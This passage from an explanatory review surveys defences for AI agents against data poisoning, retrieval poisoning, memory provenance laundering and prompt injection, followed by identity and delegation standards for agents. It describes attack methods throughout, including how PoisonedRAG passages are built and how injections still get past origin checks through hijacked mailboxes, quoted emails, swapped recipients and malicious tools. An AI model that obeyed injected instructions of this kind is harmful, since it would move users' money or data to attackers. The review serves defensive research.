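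The guidance also treats a signature traceable to a sensor as assurance that an input is not part of an attempt to copy the model or reconstruct its training data. But an attacker can make such an attempt with real photographs from a signing camera, and the Nikon Z6III signed pictures that it had not taken. One of the guidance's code samples names SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have constructed two files with the same hash. This is probably a mistake, since the other samples use the stronger SHA-256.

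Manifests are more useful after an attack is discovered. If each model's manifest lists its training datasets, a developer who learns that one dataset was poisoned can quickly find the models trained on it.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published similar advice in *AI Data Security*. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* reports that the guidance warns about split-view poisoning and frontrunning, repeats the $60 figure and recommends hashes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists content credentials, certification by data providers and signed ledgers that allow new entries but no changes to old ones.

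Such a ledger makes it hard to rewrite a dataset's history unnoticed, but the data may already be poisoned when the first entry is made. Certification at least addresses whether the data was sound when the provider collected it, though the provider may not know. Souly and colleagues' result, published five months later, means a provider who overlooks a few hundred poisoned documents could still pass on a backdoor.

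### Planted passages in a search index

A planted passage only works if the system retrieves it and the model believes it, and Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed an attack around those two conditions. Retrieval systems commonly convert every passage and every question into a list of numbers called an embedding, then fetch the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A copy of the question would match extremely well, but it would not supply the attacker's answer. The researchers therefore built each passage from two parts:

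P = S + I

I is text that leads the model to the false answer, and S is text added to make the whole passage resemble the question. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the other documents in the index.

Zou and colleagues planted five such passages for each target question in an index of 2,681,468 texts. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Paraphrasing and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability did not provide enough protection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, that plants only one passage per question. The false answer can be a plain statement, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

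Since the text looks normal, it makes sense to check its source. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short overview, recommends trust filters that let only vetted documents reach the model. It suggests scoring documents on signals such as citation counts, the author's institution and how well the text matches the topic, but it reports no tests of these scores. Scoring on topic match would help a PoisonedRAG attacker, who adds S to each passage to improve that match. The author's institution is a more useful signal if the software has verified it and not just read it in the document.

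The record also needs more detail than the name of the site. "Wikipedia" is a poor trust label because anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a dishonest employee could plant passages in a company wiki. If the index recorded which account added each passage, it could limit how many passages from one account contribute to an answer. Carlini and colleagues suggest something similar for training data, accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker could still open more accounts or buy more websites, but the attack would cost more. A strict list of approved sources would keep out passages planted by strangers, but it would also exclude accurate passages that strangers wrote.

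### How a memory loses its label

Agents that keep notes between sessions can also lose the record of where their information came from. Suppose that in March an agent reads a web page claiming that Alice's company has changed banks. At the end of the session, a language model condenses the agent's history into short notes, one of which reads "User pays Alice at the new account". In April the user asks the agent to pay Alice, and the agent retrieves the note, which now looks like the user's own preference. The web page may have been labelled as untrusted, but the system did not copy that label to the new sentence the model wrote.

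Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this memory provenance laundering. Their remedy is to stop a summary from gaining authority that its sources lacked:

authority of a claim ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support it

They rank sources in six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Only a confirmation that the platform itself records for the same user, target and kind of action can raise a claim's level. A sentence in the note saying the user confirmed something has no effect.

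Their system, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), applies the rule in three steps:

1. When the model writes a note, ordinary software attaches the source and authority level. The model cannot change them.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the software finds the notes that support its details, such as the account number. If several notes match, the one with the lowest authority counts.
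3. The software compares that authority with the risk. External notes are enough for reading and searching, but opening a saved workflow requires user history. Payments, messages, deletions and password changes require a recorded confirmation.

In the example, the account number came from a web page, so the agent would have to ask the user before paying.

Xu and colleagues tested PPMF on several sets of simulated tasks. The largest set used 3,680 web pages, about half of them malicious, adapted from a benchmark for browser agents. Each page became a stored memory that could later support an action with real consequences.

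| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Word filter on the page's HTML | 68.9% | 98.5% |
| Filter for known injection phrases | 60.9% | 98.5% |
| Filter that looks for words of confirmation | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Risk check without stored provenance | 0% | 0% |
| PPMF | 0% | 100% |

PPMF got a perfect score in a test where the researchers paired every malicious page with an unconfirmed action and every harmless page with a confirmed one. Software that simply read the confirmation record would have scored just as well. The result therefore shows only that the rule works as designed when the records are correct. The test did not measure how often real users would have to confirm things, or whether they would notice a bad request.

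The comparisons between partial versions are more informative. In one set of 30 attacks, with notes written by a small open model, 87% succeeded without a defence. Filtering the notes for signs of their origin after the model had written them made no difference, because the origin was already gone. When the model was asked to mention sources in its notes, but nothing enforced this, 97% succeeded, a difference of only three attacks. In another set, only 8% of attacks succeeded, but 99% of the malicious notes had lost their untrusted status. Even when few attacks succeed, memory can therefore contain many malicious notes that another task might act on.

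PPMF also depends on retrieving the right records. When the researchers added 20 distracting notes to each task and let the agent retrieve ten, no attack succeeded, but the system allowed only 79% of legitimate actions because it often missed the confirmation. Retrieving 20 notes raised that share to 99%. With 20% of the provenance records deleted, no attack succeeded and the system allowed 81% of legitimate actions.

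False records are more dangerous than missing ones. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10% of risky actions as less risky, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. The success rate rose roughly in line with the share of false records, which suggests that little else in the system would catch an attack once the records are wrong. The researchers recommend protecting the records with append-only logs and signed confirmations.

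The rule also does not remove false facts. An external note can still influence an answer or a search, because those actions need only external authority. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it caused an unauthorised high-risk action. They also excluded cases in which an attacker tricks the user into a genuine confirmation. If the user approves the attacker's account number as Alice's new one because the request looks routine, the platform records the approval, and the number gains the authority needed for the payment.

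## Can tracking where text came from stop an agent from obeying injected instructions?

Xu and colleagues' memory firewall checks notes from earlier sessions, but many injected instructions take effect during the same task in which the agent reads them. A defender can try to stop these by examining the content of incoming text or by recording where it came from.

### Scanning the words or labelling the source

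A scanner is usually a small classifier that looks for text resembling an injected command, then removes it or halts the agent. Attackers can get past it by rewording the command. Ma and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents. When an automated attacker rewrote its injections repeatedly, its success rate against a scanner called PIGuard rose from 0% to 26.7%. Scanners also stop harmless work. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, an agent that was not under attack completed 46.7% of tasks without PIGuard and 16.7% with it.

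Origin tracking labels each piece of text with its source, regardless of wording, and applies rules about which sources may supply values for which actions. Programmers have long used this approach, known as information-flow control, in ordinary software. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model agents in a system called CaMeL, which much of the later work builds on or uses as a comparison. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and records the source of every value the program handles. Because the program's steps come from the request, a web page that the agent reads later can supply a value but cannot add a step.

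A plan fixed in advance is a handicap when a user says that John has emailed about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions, because the agent can't know the steps until it reads the email. AgentDyn contains many tasks that force an agent to replan, and CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks when Ma and colleagues ran it. They were testing a competitor's system, so the zero may partly reflect how they set it up.

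### How ROPE checks a tool call

ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement), which Ma and colleagues proposed in August 2026, lets the agent plan as it goes and checks the values the agent puts into tool calls. Before deployment, a one-time setup lists the agent's state-changing tools and each tool's sensitive parameters, which are the ones an attacker could use to do harm. For a payment, the sensitive parameter is the recipient. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list and gave each parameter a default rule, and the researchers reviewed the result.

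The rules refer to three kinds of trusted source, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors:

- T1 is the user's request, together with identity details that the platform holds, such as the user's own email address.
- T2 is content from a source that the user named, provided the platform has authenticated that source. If the user mentions Alice, an email from her verified address qualifies.
- T3 is the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past payments.

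ROPE treats everything else as untrusted. When a request arrives, it works as follows:

1. A language model called the router reads the request, the default rules and trusted account facts such as the user's contacts. It lists the sources that the user named and changes any default rule that does not fit the task. It never sees emails, web pages or other tool output, so text planted there cannot influence it.
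2. As the agent works, ordinary software called the origin labeler sorts each tool output by its source. It relies on the platform's metadata and ignores what the text says. It treats a web page or file as one untrusted block, even if the user named the file, unless it can trace the whole block to an authenticated identity. From an order history, it accepts the order numbers that the platform generated but not the product descriptions that sellers wrote.
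3. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, a verifier checks every sensitive parameter against its rule and blocks the call if any value fails. No language model takes part in this step. Read-only calls always pass.

| Rule | Values that it accepts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Those found in T1 | A new password |
| SOURCED | Those found in T1 or T2 | The recipient of a payment |
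| RECORD | Those found in T1 or T3 | The order to refund |
| CONST or ONEOF | One value, or a short list, that the router derived from the request | A repository's new owner |
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router replaces the rule with a target that the user named | Deleting a repository |
| DEST | Any file path outside system folders and credential stores | Saving a download |
| FREE | Anything | A value that the user left to a web page |

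For the first three rules, the test is:

rule m accepts value v ⇔ v occurs whole in some text c, and c comes from an anchor that m allows

Requiring a whole match stops an attacker from using part of a longer name. If Alice's email mentions notevil.com, the verifier does not count the evil.com inside it as a match, because the letter before it belongs to the same name.

### Two guarantees and three assumptions

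Ma and colleagues prove two properties. The first, origin soundness, covers parameters with a PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD rule:

ROPE accepts v ⇒ v occurs in a text from T1, T2 or T3

An account number that appears only in text an attacker could have written therefore never reaches a payment's recipient field under these rules. The second property is paraphrase invariance. Let D(v, C, U) be ROPE's decision on value v, given trusted text C and untrusted text U. For any other untrusted text U′,

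D(v, C, U) = D(v, C, U′)

A cleverly worded injection may change what the agent tries to do, but it cannot change whether ROPE accepts a particular value.

The proofs depend on three assumptions about the platform:

- A1, origin integrity: the labels are truthful, so the named source really wrote any text that carries its name.
- A2, record integrity: the user's records contain only values of trusted origin.
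- A3, enumeration completeness: the setup listed every state-changing tool and every parameter that could cause harm.

Paraphrase invariance needs only A1. A2 can become false during a task if the agent copies an attacker's value into a record and later reads it back as trusted, much as a summary can lose its label in memory. Ma and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every value the agent writes to a trusted record passes a check at least as strict as any later use of the record requires. The platform may also write values it generated itself to a trusted record.

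A3 looks optimistic for payments. The researchers' tables mark only the recipient as a sensitive parameter of the payment tool, so nothing checks the amount. An injected sentence could make the agent pay Alice ten times what the user owes her. The researchers concede that origin checks work poorly for computed numbers, since a correct total may not appear in any source. A separate spending limit would be an obvious addition.

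### Alice's invoice under the rules

Suppose again that a user writes "Pay the invoice that Alice sent", and the account number is in the body of an email. The router finds Alice in the user's contacts and lists her address as a named source. The recipient field keeps its default rule, SOURCED.

If an attacker puts Alice's name on an email from another address, the labeler uses the verified address and leaves the email out of T2. ROPE then refuses the account number, however convincing the message looks. It also refuses a stranger's properly signed invoice, because the user did not name the stranger. An altered message should fail the mail system's signature check and therefore arrive without a verified sender.

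ROPE does not catch an attack sent from Alice's hijacked mailbox. The labeler places the attacker's email in T2 because it comes from her real address, and the verifier accepts the payment because the false account number appears in full in a T2 email. This does not contradict the proof, because A1 requires that Alice wrote every message sent under her name.

A RECORD rule would catch this fraud if the user had paid Alice before, because the new number would not match the payment log. It would also block the payment until the user typed the number into the request if Alice really had changed banks or if this was her first invoice. That inconvenience seems acceptable for large payments.

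Attackers can also exploit quoted text, because the labeler assigns a whole email to its verified sender. If Alice replies to a stranger, copies the user in, and leaves the stranger's message quoted below hers, the stranger's account number occurs in an email from Alice. Strictly, this also breaks A1, since Alice did not write the quoted lines. But mail systems authenticate the sender of a message and do not identify the author of each line.

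Many invoices arrive as attached files, and with these ROPE makes the opposite error of blocking legitimate payments. In one test without any attack, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The correct account number appeared only in the bill, an unsigned file, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would have blocked a payment to a fraudulent account number for the same reason. Signed bills would help, but only if the agent's software carried the result of the signature check through to the payment step.

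### Security and completed tasks on AgentDyn

AgentDyn has 20 tasks in each of three simulated settings: a code-hosting site, a shop and daily life. Ma and colleagues ran the tasks without an attack, then paired them with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The results below are for an agent using GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
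| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Restating the user's instructions | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| PIGuard | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

ROPE completed 22 of the 60 tasks, compared with 28 for the undefended agent and 11 for DRIFT. Only two of the 560 attacks succeeded against ROPE. CaMeL stopped all of them, but an agent that does nothing would too, so neither the security column nor the task-completion column means much alone.

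DRIFT predicts from the request which steps and values the task will need, then uses a language model to judge any departures from that prediction. In one task, Lily had emailed a link to a document, and the user wanted a summary sent back to her. DRIFT predicted the wrong address for Lily and rejected the correct one when the agent found it in her email, so the summary went to the wrong address. PFI hides untrusted values from the model that plans the task. When the user asked the agent to find Alice's address in the inbox and send her some access keys, the planner could not see the address, so it invented one and sent the keys there. ROPE completed both tasks because it let the agent read the real addresses and checked them afterwards.

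Much of ROPE's advantage, however, comes from its router. The router in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agent it protected. When GPT-4o-mini did the routing as well, the agent completed 20.0% of the tasks, barely more than with DRIFT, and 1.6% of attacks succeeded. Weaker routers also relaxed the default rules more often. Ma and colleagues therefore tried ignoring every change that loosened a rule, and no attack then succeeded with any of the four routers they tested. With Opus 4.8, this precaution did not reduce the number of tasks completed, so there seems to be little reason for a deployment to leave it out.

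The share of tasks an agent can still complete under ROPE also varies with the model. Ma and colleagues emphasise the GPT-4o result, where ROPE kept 84% of the undefended agent's completed tasks. For the other three models, the share was between 59% and 79%. On AgentDojo, where requests spell out more of the details, ROPE no longer had a clear advantage over DRIFT. Its advantage is in tasks where the user leaves the agent to find a value. Members of the ROPE team also worked on AgentDyn and DRIFT, so an independent comparison would be useful.

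The four agent models date from 2024 (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B). Newer models such as Opus 5 already resist nearly all injections without anything like ROPE, although on different tests, so the fall from 49.6% to 0.3% probably overstates what ROPE would add to a current model. It would still be useful for stopping the rare injection that works, because the verifier does not depend on the model's judgement.

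More capable agents might also change how much ROPE interferes with ordinary tasks. Across both benchmarks and all the models, 215 of 411 runs failed without an attack, and ROPE had blocked a call in only 96 of them. Most of the others also failed with no defence. As agents make fewer mistakes of their own, blocked calls could account for a larger share of the failures. In 83 of the 96 cases, the value the agent needed appeared only in untrusted content, and a more capable agent cannot change that.

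### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of injections may fail once attackers learn how it works. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, a program that rewrites each injection over six rounds and keeps the most successful version. On AgentDyn, the success rate of attacks against ROPE stayed at or below 0.2% for the three models tested. Against DRIFT, it rose from 3.2% to 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B.

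AutoDojo was not a very strong attacker. Against agents with no defence, its rewritten injections did worse than the originals on all three models, with the success rate falling from 49.6% to 37.0% on GPT-4o-mini. The ROPE result is more believable because paraphrase invariance predicts it. A human attacker who understood ROPE would probably spend little time on wording and instead try to get a value into a trusted source, for instance through a quoted email.

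Ma and colleagues also tried attacks that spread a malicious goal over several harmless-looking steps. This does not change where the attacker's account number comes from. The attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo and never against ROPE.

### Origin labels inside the model

ROPE leaves the language model as it is and checks its output. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the labels into the model. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer gives each token one of four "ring" numbers:

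- Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions.
- Ring 1 is for the model's own earlier output.
- Ring 2 is for the user's text and other permitted content.
- Ring 3 is for untrusted outside content.

The application assigns the numbers before the model runs, and the model adds a learned signal for the ring to each token's representation.

The main change is to attention, the step in which a model works out how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Ordinarily the score for token i drawing on token j depends only on the vectors q and k that the model computes for them, and on their length d. Zhang and colleagues add a term for the two rings:

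score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

B starts at a strongly negative value when text in ring 1 or 2 attends to text in ring 3, and at zero otherwise. Attention gives almost no weight to tokens with very low scores, so little information passes from untrusted text into the answer. The researchers then train the model in two stages, first on ordinary tasks with ring numbers attached and then on examples of injection.

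With Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 17% to 33% of the time on four test sets before the change and less than 1% of the time afterwards. A model with the same injection training but no rings did almost as well on the test set that resembled its training data, but on one unfamiliar set 8.6% of attacks worked against it, compared with none against the model with rings. Two attacks that used full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, down from about 50%.

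When Zhang and colleagues switched off B in the finished model, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original Llama. The model had apparently learned little resistance of its own, and B had been hiding the injected text from it.

Hiding text works well only if the software can identify which text to hide. In the injection training data and the matching test set, the researchers put only the injected sentence in ring 3 and the surrounding document in ring 2. A real application cannot identify the attacker's sentence, as the researchers state in their threat model, so it would have to put the whole document in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then suppresses useful content along with the attack. With Alice's email in ring 3, the agent can barely use the account number it needs, but moving the email to ring 2 would give a hijacker's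 instructions the same standing as the user's.

The test of general ability does not measure this loss because its questions came without untrusted documents. In that test, judges preferred the modified Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, which is close to parity. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved an agent using tools. The design might suit an application that can cleanly separate trusted from untrusted text, but the evidence so far does not show that it can protect an agent whose job is to act on outside documents.

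### Labels on hidden content

A label is useless if the software attaches it too late. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) consider an email whose signature contains a company logo with an instruction hidden in its pixels or metadata. Text scanners miss the instruction. Later, a tool extracts it and one agent passes it to another, which treats it as the first agent's normal output.

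Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, works in the layer that handles tool calls under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. "Decode-time" refers to the moment when a tool turns concealed data into readable text, and has nothing to do with how a language model generates tokens. The layer labels a tool's output as follows:

output is untrusted ⇔ the tool is a decoder, or any of its inputs is untrusted

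Decoders include tools that extract hidden data and tools that read text in images. The layer protects each label with an HMAC, a code that exposes changes, as a signature does. Unlike a signature, an HMAC is made and checked with the same secret key, which only the layer has. The layer also keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context, so a compromised agent cannot get approval by showing a valid label from a harmless value. Before a critical call, such as sending an email or exporting passwords, the layer checks this record and blocks the call if it finds untrusted content.

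Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden instructions. All of them worked against the undefended system, 62.5% got past a keyword scanner, and none got past the new defence. Ordinary label tracking did equally well while the labels stayed within one trusted system, but failed once the labels passed through a compromised agent. The HMAC and the independent record therefore matter most where several agents hand work to one another.

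The attack is less practical than it sounds, because the victim's agent has to run a tool that can extract the message. In one of the three hiding methods, a password determines which pixels carry the message, so the tool would need the attacker's password. Few email assistants are likely to have a reason to run such a tool. Hiding the text in the image's metadata is more plausible.

The defence also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Agents completed only 67% of legitimate tasks until the researchers added an audited procedure for marking decoded content as trusted, which raised the figure to 100%. If Alice sends a scanned invoice, a tool has to read the text in the image, so the account number starts out untrusted and the payment needs that procedure. Whoever approves the number has to decide whether it is right, which the label doesn't show. The defence also assumes that every tool call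 goes through the layer and that the layer is secure.

### PROVISO and learned decisions

ROPE and the MCP defence follow written rules, whereas *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to decide. The network sits between the agent and its tools, and chooses between the action that the agent proposes and an alternative, which can be a refusal or a different course of action. It receives text tagged with one of four roles: trusted, external, proposed action or alternative. The same sentence therefore produces a different input depending on whether it came from the user or a web page. The network learns to estimate the value of each action from examples with known outcomes. It picks the action with the higher estimate, after an adjustment that sets how cautious it should be.

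In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice says to pay account C, and the agent proposes paying C. A defence that can only block actions would stop the theft but leave the invoice unpaid, whereas PROVISO can choose an alternative that pays B. This works because the user supplied account B. If the user says only "Pay the invoice that Alice sent", the account number has to come from external text, so an attacker who has hijacked Alice's email account can supply the wrong one.

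On AgentDojo, with the much newer Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PROVISO completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, and attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of cases. With the same agent, DRIFT completed 81.0%, and attackers succeeded in 0.32% of cases. Without an attack, DRIFT completed 84.5% of these tasks, compared with 18.3% on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini. We can't tell from these figures whether the benchmark or the model matters more, because both differ, but no single number describes how much a defence reduces task completion.

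The AgentDojo result also provides little evidence about provenance labels, because external text reached the network only inside the records of the two candidate actions, without its own label. A simulated payment task, in which trusted and external information disagreed in a quarter of cases, gives more direct evidence. When Yan and colleagues prevented the network from consulting its sources a second time, its score fell from 88.5% to 78.5%, with a much larger drop in cases where the sources disagreed. Unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4% either way, so consulting the sources again mainly helped the agent finish legitimate payments.

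PROVISO needs labelled examples from each new setting, and the researchers fitted it separately for every benchmark. To choose between two courses of action, it has to try both in a copy of the environment, which many real services do not offer. The researchers also did not test attacks designed against it. This omission matters more for PROVISO than for ROPE, because PROVISO's network reads the attacker's text and may respond to its wording, with no equivalent of ROPE's paraphrase invariance.

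### Harm that passes an origin check

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the non-adaptive tests on both benchmarks. In seven, the user had relied entirely on untrusted content for a sensitive value, and the router had relaxed the rule to allow this. The other 44 involved free text or needed no tool call.

Free text accounted for 21. In a typical case, the user asked the agent to summarise an article Bob had posted and send the summary to Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link to a suspicious website, and the agent did so. ROPE accepted the call because the user had named Alice, and a message can legitimately contain almost any words. Checking the origin of every web address in an outgoing message would have stopped this attack, but it would also block useful links from the article and would not stop a false statement in the summary.

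An injection can also make the agent choose wrongly among permitted values. Suppose the user asks for a contract to go to Alice and a party invitation to Bob. Both addresses are in the request, and ROPE's rule for the recipient field stays the same throughout the task. If an injected instruction swaps the two, the verifier accepts both emails. Ma and colleagues argue that the damage is limited because the attacker cannot add an address of their own. This argument is more reassuring for payments than for confidential documents, which may cause harm if any wrong person reads them.

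Malicious tools defeat the check more completely, because ROPE assumes that the agent's tools work as described. A malicious payment tool could receive the right account number and still send the money elsewhere, so developers have to vet tools before installing them. PROVISO can help because it also checks skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. On one benchmark, it caught 82.7% of malicious skills, missing about one in six, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

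The largest group, 23 of the 51, involved no tool call, so ROPE had nothing to check. Planted text led the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the attack succeeded as soon as the recommendation appeared in the agent's reply to the user. If the user then asks the agent to book that hotel by name, ROPE accepts the hotel as the user's choice because the name appears in the user's own request.

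## How does an agent prove who it is and on whose behalf it acts?

ROPE and the other defences above run on the agent's side, where software has access to the user's request and every document the agent has read. The shop, bank or mail server at the other end receives only the agent's request and any credentials attached to it. From these, it has to work out which agent sent the request and whether the user agreed to it.

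### Four things an identity can name

Imagine a company, Errand, that runs a shopping assistant. If a shop asks who sent a request, there are at least four correct answers:

- The operator is Errand, the company that runs the agent.
- The software is the assistant program and its language model, in a particular version and configuration.
- The running instance is the process that sent this request.
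- The principal is the customer for whom the agent is shopping.

A shop that wants to slow down a badly behaved crawler needs to know who operates it. A credential that names Errand isn't enough for a bank deciding whether to release money, because the bank needs to know which principal the agent is acting for.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a review of about 80 sources, makes similar distinctions. It splits the software into the model and the configured agent because it locates most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration. An attacker can inject text into an agent's instructions or steal its credentials without changing the model.

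Human logins rely on things that are hard to duplicate, such as a face or a phone. But an operator can copy an agent's model file, program or key any number of times, and the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, some of which finish before an ordinary login session would expire. A service can't recognise an agent by its behaviour either, since the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs.

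Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are fixed codes that give a program access to a service. If ten agents use one key, the service's log cannot show which of them deleted a file.

### One signed web request

Many websites recognise automated visitors by their IP address or by the User-Agent header, a line in which the visiting program names itself. Anyone can copy the header, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the design. This September draft, still a working document, was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's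 technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

Suppose Errand's agent wants to read a page in an online toner shop:

1. Errand creates a key pair. Its agents sign with the private key, and Errand lists the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent writes an ordinary web request and adds three headers. The Signature-Agent header gives the web address under which the shop can find Errand's directory.
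3. The Signature-Input header lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a hash that identifies the key. The covered parts must include the Signature-Agent entry and either the shop's host name or the full address of the page.
4. The Signature header holds the signature itself, which the agent computes over those parts.
5. The shop's server looks for this key among the keys it already holds for Errand's address. If it finds none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
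6. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, then applies its own policy to Errand's address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

In step 5 the server has to look up the address and the key together. If it searched by key alone, an attacker could get a key accepted under their own address, then sign requests that name Errand's address, and the server would attribute those requests to Errand.

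A successful check shows that someone holding a key published at Errand's address signed the covered parts. The address stays the same when Errand changes its keys, so the shop can also recognise a returning visitor. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for the request. An operator with a bad record can set up a new address. The signature doesn't identify the customer either, and the draft warns against tying keys to individual people because websites could use them for tracking.

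A valid signature may also accompany a request that Errand never sent. If the signature covers only the shop's host name, it remains valid for any page, action or content on that site until it expires. Someone who can read the signed request, for instance in a badly protected log, could copy its headers into a request that places an order. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours. An agent can narrow the signature by also covering the type of request, the page's path and a hash of the content. The draft makes these optional, partly because most automated requests only read pages. That is reasonable for a crawler, but a shop should require all three at checkout.

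If someone steals Errand's private key, Errand can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Each server keeps accepting the stolen key until its saved copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

### Credentials for the user, the software and the process

Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other systems. People commonly delegate by giving the agent their password, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The service then cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and its records attribute the agent's actions to the user.

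OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, lets a user give an app access without sharing a password with it. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server gives the app a token that allows only certain kinds of access, called its scope. If an agent reuses the user's token, the service cannot tell the agent from the user. In an on-behalf-of flow, the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token. The server then issues a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent, so a service can block the agent without locking out the user.

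Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a private key and requires a fresh signature with each request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token. Another extension, CIBA, lets an agent request permission when the user is away. The agent contacts the login provider, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token once the user approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that need approval often.

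The authorisation server also has to identify the software making the request. Developers traditionally registered each app with each server in advance, which is impractical for an agent that may connect to any of thousands of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, an app can instead use a web address as its ID. The developer publishes a client metadata document there, which lists the app's name, the addresses where the server may send the user after login and, optionally, the app's public keys. The document contains the address owner's claims about the app. Any program can present the same address, so the server needs further evidence, such as a signature from a listed key, to confirm that the request comes from that app. Web Bot Auth can also use these documents as a source of keys.

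SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifies running processes inside an organisation. A new process has nobody to type in its first password, so SPIRE, the software that usually implements SPIFFE, inspects the process from outside. It checks details such as the user account the process runs under and the hash of its program image. If they match an entry the operator registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. Two processes with these certificates can authenticate each other without a shared secret. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production. An operator can register many copies of a program under one name, but then needs other records to tell them apart.

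Google designed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for agents that deal with other companies' agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card to protect it from changes, but no outside party has to confirm what the publisher wrote in it.

Payments need a record of what the user agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. An intent mandate sets limits for an agent that shops while the user is away. A cart mandate covers an exact list of goods at an exact price. A payment mandate shows the card network and issuer that an agent took part.

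### One purchase from consent to merchant

On Friday a user asks Errand's assistant to buy toner for her printer by Monday, for at most $80. Her phone displays these limits, and she signs them with a key stored on the phone. She also logs in to her account at the toner shop and allows the assistant to use it. Errand's cloud starts a process for the job. The process finds the shop's sales agent through its Agent Card and uses signed requests to read the product pages.

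The shop offers a cartridge for $72 and signs the cart. The assistant could now buy it under the intent mandate, but this shop wants confirmation, so the user checks the cart on her phone and signs it. Few real purchases would use every credential in this example, but each proves a different link:

| Credential | Who signs or issues it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The user | Her key approved these limits | Which product the agent will choose |
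| SPIFFE certificate | Errand | Errand registered this process | What the process will do |
| Client metadata document | Errand publishes it | Errand's website describes this app | Whether the program quoting it is that app |
| On-behalf-of token | The shop's authorisation server | The user let this agent use her account | Whether she wants this order |
| Signed Agent Card | The shop | The shop's key signed this description | Whether the description is true |
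| Web Bot Auth signature | Errand's agent | A key in Errand's directory signed this request | Who the customer is |
| Cart mandate | The shop, then the user | Both approved these goods at this price | Whether the shop will deliver them |
| Payment mandate | The user | She approved the payment, and an agent took part | Whether the goods are as described |

The shop never sees the SPIFFE certificate, which Errand uses internally. It therefore has to trust Errand to run its own systems properly.

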